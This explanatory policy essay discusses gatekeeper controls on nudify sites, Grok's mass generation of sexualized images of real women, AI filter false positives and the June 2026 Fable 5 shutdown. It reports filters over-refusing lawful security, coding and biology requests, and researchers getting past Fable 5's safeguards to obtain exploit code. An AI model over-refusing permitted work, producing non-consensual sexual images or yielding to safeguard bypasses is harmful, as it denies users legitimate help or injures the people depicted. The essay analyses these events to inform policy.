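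Some of these people may not know that they are breaking the law. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue quotes a 4chan user who argued that a fake nude cannot be illegal because the naked version does not exist. Britain's advertisements warning young people about booters seem to have worked partly by correcting such mistakes. A quarter of visits to the busiest nudify sites come from search engines, where similar warnings would be cheap to try.

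### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

The Take It Down Act also imposes a gatekeeper duty. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to offer a way to request the removal of an intimate image, and they must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) puts the penalty at up to $53,088 per violation. The agency also opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act.

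This is an improvement for a victim whose picture is on a large social network, because she no longer needs to find the person who posted it. It does much less to reduce the number of images people make. A nudify site delivers its pictures to the customer, who can share them in a private chat that no platform moderator sees.

The FTC has sent letters warning 12 nudify companies that they appeared to be breaking the Act because they had no process for victims to request removal. A company could add a request form to fix that violation and continue to sell fake nudes.

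### What happened when Grok stopped

Grok provides the best evidence about the effect of changing an AI image tool. In December 2025, Grok's developer, xAI, gave all users features to generate and edit images, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia. People could reply to a woman's photo on X and ask Grok to undress her. Grok posted the result publicly, where she and her followers could see it.

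The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the New York Times found at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. It also cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, which estimated 3 million sexualized images of all kinds in 11 days from a sample of 20,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the CCDH figure includes images made from text alone, which may not show a real person. At the CCDH's estimated rate, Grok would have posted another 546,000 sexualized images in the 48 hours that the Take It Down Act allows for removing one.

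Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok, and other governments opened or widened investigations. On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image editing to paying users, which Virginia alleges in a lawsuit "simply made that generation profitable." On January 14, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people in images. Some countries then lifted their bans, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026).

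The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 public posts between November 2025 and April 1, 2026, that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most came between the end of December and January 11, at a rate of at least 15,000 a day. The count fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. March's rate, about 500 a day, was roughly 97 percent lower than the rate around the start of January. Grok also appeared to have stopped producing the images.

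Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because requests peaked with the news coverage and began to fall before the January 14 change. The count also covers only public posts on X. Virginia's lawsuit alleges that people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website, and that xAI was slow to stop users from sharing prompts that got around its limits. Images from December were still on X in late March.

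People who wanted fake nudes could also get them elsewhere. Patane saw X users asking Grok which app had made an image or which one was best, and Grok replied with links to nudify services. There are no monthly figures on how many people followed those links. Still, finding another site, paying for it and posting the picture under one's own account takes more effort than typing a reply to Grok, and the victim is less likely to see the result.

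Formal penalties have come much more slowly than the change to Grok. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened the investigation described in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. It was still investigating in October 2026, when it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and user complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued xAI's parent company, SpaceX, and related firms on November 23. The threat of bans and fines probably helped persuade xAI to act in January, before anyone had imposed a penalty.

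### Is offering the tool the wrong?

Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that regulators should treat a tool's ability to make these images as a violation in itself. Rules for online platforms assume that a user creates the content and the platform only hosts it, but when Grok makes the image and posts it, the platform is also the creator. Deleting pictures and banning users handles individual cases but leaves the tool able to produce more. The article compares this approach to product safety law, which can hold a manufacturer responsible for a dangerous design even if the customer misused the product.

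The article also explains why blocking requests only in countries that object, as X did, is a poor remedy. A person in Britain can be harmed by an image made abroad, and users can disguise their location, so the control has to apply wherever the image is made.

Masnick and Moody, who write for the technology blog Techdirt, warn that laws against nudification tools can reach too far. Minnesota's law covers images that show the inner thigh, even if the person in the image did not object. Masnick thinks a better-drafted law could be justified, but that this one violates the constitutional right to free speech. Elon Musk sued to overturn it. In September 2026 a judge declined to block the law for now, finding no irreparable harm because Musk had waited almost three months to sue. The ruling did not settle whether the law is too broad.

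Writing "without consent" into the law answers only part of this objection. A photo doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to have it edited, so an image generator's filter will also block an adult who wants to edit their own picture. That seems a small loss compared with the harm from Grok, and a company could let adults verify that a photo is of them. The case for blocking is weaker for some other capabilities that Just Security would treat the same way, such as writing malware, because security workers often need the same help as attackers.

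The European Union has adopted much of the Just Security approach. Under a ban that took effect on December 2, 2026, companies may not sell AI systems intended to make sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban also covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). This provision could apply to a general chatbot like Grok, whose owner has assets and customers in Europe.

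The ban will be harder to enforce against the dedicated sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 14 companies behind the sites it studied, and none was both registered in a single country and transparent about its ownership. One of the busiest sites has registrations in England and Belize, and its terms of service say that Estonian law applies.

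## What do these controls cost lawful users, and who decides?

A control that applies to everyone will stop some lawful users, and because offenders are rare, it can easily stop more lawful users than offenders. Suppose an AI company has 10 million users, 1,000 of them malicious. A check that catches 90 percent of the offenders and wrongly stops 1 percent of everyone else would block 900 offenders and about 100,000 lawful users, or 111 for each offender. To reduce that to one for each offender, the company could wrongly stop no more than about one in 11,000 lawful users.

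Few checks are that accurate, but the company can limit who faces them and let blocked users appeal. It can vet and exempt people who need the blocked function, as AI companies do with their access tiers for security work. It can also apply the check only when someone asks for something dangerous, such as a working attack program.

The table uses invented numbers for each option. Vetting exempts 40,000 of the lawful users the check would have stopped, along with 50 offenders who have false papers. Half of all blocked users appeal, and reviewers judge 90 percent of the appeals correctly. The narrow trigger covers 50,000 lawful users and 800 offenders. It still catches 90 percent of the offenders, but it also stops 20 percent of the lawful users because their requests look much more like an attacker's.

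| Design | Offenders blocked | Lawful users blocked | Lawful users per offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 900 | 99,990 | 111 |
| Check with vetting | 850 | 59,990 | 71 |
| Check with appeals | 855 | 54,995 | 64 |
| Narrow trigger | 720 | 10,000 | 14 |
| Narrow trigger with appeals | 684 | 5,500 | 8 |

The narrow trigger helps most, but it misses 180 offenders the broad check would have caught. Appeals take fairly little staff time to review. At 15 minutes each, the roughly 50,000 appeals against the broad check would occupy seven reviewers for a year. But half of the wrongly blocked users never appeal, and a group with thousands of accounts could automate its own appeals.

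These ratios don't measure how much each person loses. A programmer whose question goes to a slightly weaker model may lose a few minutes, and 111 such delays could be worth accepting to stop one serious attack, but someone who can no longer take card payments may lose their livelihood.

### Lawful businesses that lost card payments

Pressure from card networks shut down most sellers of pirated software, but it can also affect businesses that break no law. In 2021 Mastercard set new rules for websites that sell pornography, which it said would address trafficking, exploitation and the abuse of minors. In the letter *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and allied groups asked the FTC to investigate those rules as an unfair business practice.

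The rules require payment processors to register every adult site with Mastercard and certify that it complies. Each site must report flagged content every month and, on request, give Mastercard a login to everything on the site. Sites may not "purport" to offer illegal content. According to the ACLU, processors and sites have read this as a ban on anything that looks non-consensual, which covers a lot of legal material. The ACLU also says that small sites with cheaper moderation may not be able to comply.

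The ACLU cites a survey of 105 people who make adult content. Ninety percent said Mastercard's policy had harmed them in at least one way, such as a closed account or an interrupted payment, and 78 percent said it had affected their ability to make ends meet. People the policy had hurt were probably more likely to respond. The ACLU also says Mastercard has not shown any benefit from the rules to weigh against these harms.

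Government officials can use the same pressure. In 2009 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of the Illinois county that includes Chicago, lost a lawsuit against Craigslist over advertisements for adult services. In 2015 he wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop handling payments for Backpage, a classified advertising site with a section for similar advertisements, and both stopped within days. Backpage sued Dart, and a federal appeals court ruled that his letters were an unconstitutional threat, because an official may not suppress speech by pressuring the companies that speakers depend on. The court could order Dart to stop, but it did not make the card companies resume handling payments for Backpage.

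Dart's suspicions were well founded. Federal authorities seized Backpage in 2018, and its chief executive pleaded guilty to conspiring to facilitate prostitution. But everyone who advertised on the site had lost the ability to pay by card almost three years before that plea.

In July 2025 Valve, which runs the game store Steam, removed many adult games and banned content that might break its payment companies' rules. Itch.io, a smaller store, hid its adult games from search. A campaign group called Collective Shout had asked payment companies to act against games that depict rape and incest. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game and that it allows all lawful purchases. Valve replied that payment processors had contacted it and cited a Mastercard rule against sales that could damage its brand. A developer whose game disappeared had no obvious place to appeal, since each company could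 say another was responsible.

### Security work that AI filters block

AI filters probably stop programmers and security staff more often than most other users, because their work can look like an attacker's. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, along with harmful and ambiguous ones. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that fewer harmful requests would get through. When the filter blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8.

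OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a way to catch some filtering mistakes earlier. When a filter flags a high-risk answer, the model may pause while a larger model reads the conversation and decides whether to withhold the answer. This review can spare a lawful user a mistaken refusal, but it delays the answer. OpenAI still expected to block some legitimate work. Neither announcement gives the share of lawful requests that the filters stop, which outsiders would need to work out how many lawful users are blocked for each offender.

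### The June 2026 shutdown

In June 2026 one government letter cut off far more lawful users than these filters did. On June 2 President Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to show the government powerful new models up to 30 days before release. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had told officials about the release several times and they had not objected.

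Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found prompts that got past Fable 5's filters. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on June 11 during a White House call about something else. Officials urged him to tell the Treasury secretary, and he did that day. At least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios.

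On June 12 officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the new models, then gave it 90 minutes to do so. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter that required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

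The administration blamed Anthropic. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune (2026). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an unnamed official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us."

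Officials were also uneasy about who had access to Mythos. They had approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

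Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter against the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos said the model's ability to write a "proof of concept," which demonstrates a flaw, had alarmed the White House. Attackers can build on a proof of concept, but defenders use it to understand what to fix. The letter argued that other models could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and received Amazon's report from Anthropic, said the researchers had asked the model what any defender would ask.

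Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company had a strong interest in that result, but Stamos and Moussouris had reached a similar view. If they were right, the bypass gave attackers no new capability, while the order took the strongest models away from defenders. The administration had a stronger case that others might soon have found something worse, since Amazon had needed at most two days to get past what Anthropic called its strongest safeguards.

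The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, as Moussouris had predicted any fix would. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained the model now refused basic biology questions too.

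OpenAI faced a milder restriction without a formal order. On June 26, at the administration's request, it released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 government-approved customers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI objected to making such lists the default, arguing that they keep the best tools from defenders and other users. The Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, evaluated the model, and OpenAI released it to the public on July 9, according to Quartz (2026).

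### Rules that only some companies have read

Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the June letter was "on very shaky legal ground," because Congress never designed the powers behind it for models used through an API. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control agency BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He denied that a phone call had prompted it and said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, citing CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong, though that does not show what they thought on June 12.

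Kessler also told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the June executive order, which calls participation voluntary. The administration finalized the details of its review framework in August but had not released them by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). They were still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only.

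The secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large AI companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A coalition from the left and the right wants the administration to publish the rules.

AI companies make similar choices about their own customers. By June, organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and Axios warned that AI companies were helping to decide which security firms can use the best tools. Anthropic also sells a tool that patches flaws, so it may be choosing which of its competitors get its strongest model. Anthropic's October rules at least list the requirements for applicants, which the White House framework does not. But a new testing firm must wait a year for the higher tier, while established rivals can already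 sell work done with the model.

The government could press for wider access instead of narrower. In a May letter to the national cyber director, members of Congress called for expanding controlled access for trusted defenders (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026).

### Notice, evidence and appeal

A customer whose account a company closes may get only a form email, while someone charged with a crime in the United States is told the charge, can see the evidence, gets a hearing before an independent judge and can appeal a conviction. The constitutional right to due process binds governments, not companies, which owe their customers mostly what the contract promises.

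American courts decide how much process a government owes people using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case about disability benefits. They weigh how much the person could lose, how likely a mistake is, how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden it would place on the government. The same test is a reasonable guide for companies. A filter that sends a coding question to a weaker model needs little more than a notice. A payment processor that cuts off someone's income should give a reason and let a person review the decision quickly. A government order that disables a product for hundreds of millions of people needs far more process than a 90-minute deadline allows.

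Some of these safeguards already exist. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms must explain why they removed a post or suspended an account. They must also handle complaints for free and may not leave decisions on those complaints entirely to software. Since April 2026 British banks have generally had to give customers with new contracts 90 days' notice and a specific reason before closing an account, with exceptions for suspected serious crime. Under the Santa Clara Principles, which civil liberties groups and academics first published in 2018, platforms should give users notice, offer an appeal to a human and publish figures on how much they remove. None of these rules lets a game developer appeal against a card network's decision.

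For AI models, the open letter's signatories asked for public rule-making, transparent enforcement with time to fix problems, and restrictions no wider than safety requires, according to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026). Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law. It has also proposed scoring each way around a model's safeguards on four questions: how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first question, but perhaps not on the third, because the prompts were simple. The overall score would therefore depend on how the scorers weigh the four answers.

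### Why gatekeepers keep quiet

Explaining a decision can help an adversary adapt, since illegal pharmacies and distillers both look for signs that someone has noticed them. Sometimes the law forbids an explanation, as when an American bank reports a customer for suspicious activity and cannot legally tell the customer. Explanations also take staff time and can give a customer grounds to sue.

These are good reasons to hide how a company detects abuse, but much weaker reasons to hide its rules. Similarly, criminal laws are public, but police keep some of their methods confidential. An offender whose account has been closed already knows the company noticed something, and naming the rule they broke tells them little more. Giving suspected distillers worse answers does have to stay secret to work, and an honest customer who gets those answers can't appeal a restriction they don't know about.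 The company therefore needs some other check, such as regular audits of a sample of those accounts.

Appeals can also require people to give up some privacy. The easiest way to keep fake accounts from flooding the appeals system is to ask for identity documents, which a dissident or a sex worker may have good reason to withhold.

### Is a blocked request better than an arrest?

Infrastructure controls can intrude on people much less than policing does. A firewall that is on by default stops a worm without anyone searching a home, questioning a suspect or giving someone a criminal record. A person wrongly blocked by a filter usually loses a transaction or an answer, which is much less than the job and freedom a person can lose through a mistaken arrest. Mail providers stop spam by refusing connections from known bad addresses, and police would have to read a great many private messages to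 stop as much.

That argument is strongest for controls that treat everyone alike and record nothing, such as an engine immobilizer. It is weaker for controls that treat people differently, because the gatekeeper has to watch them first. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate ways around the safeguards. Mastercard can demand to see everything on an adult site, and South Korea's real-name law left websites holding their users' identity data. American police generally need a warrant to read a customer's private messages, but a company can give itself access through its terms of service.
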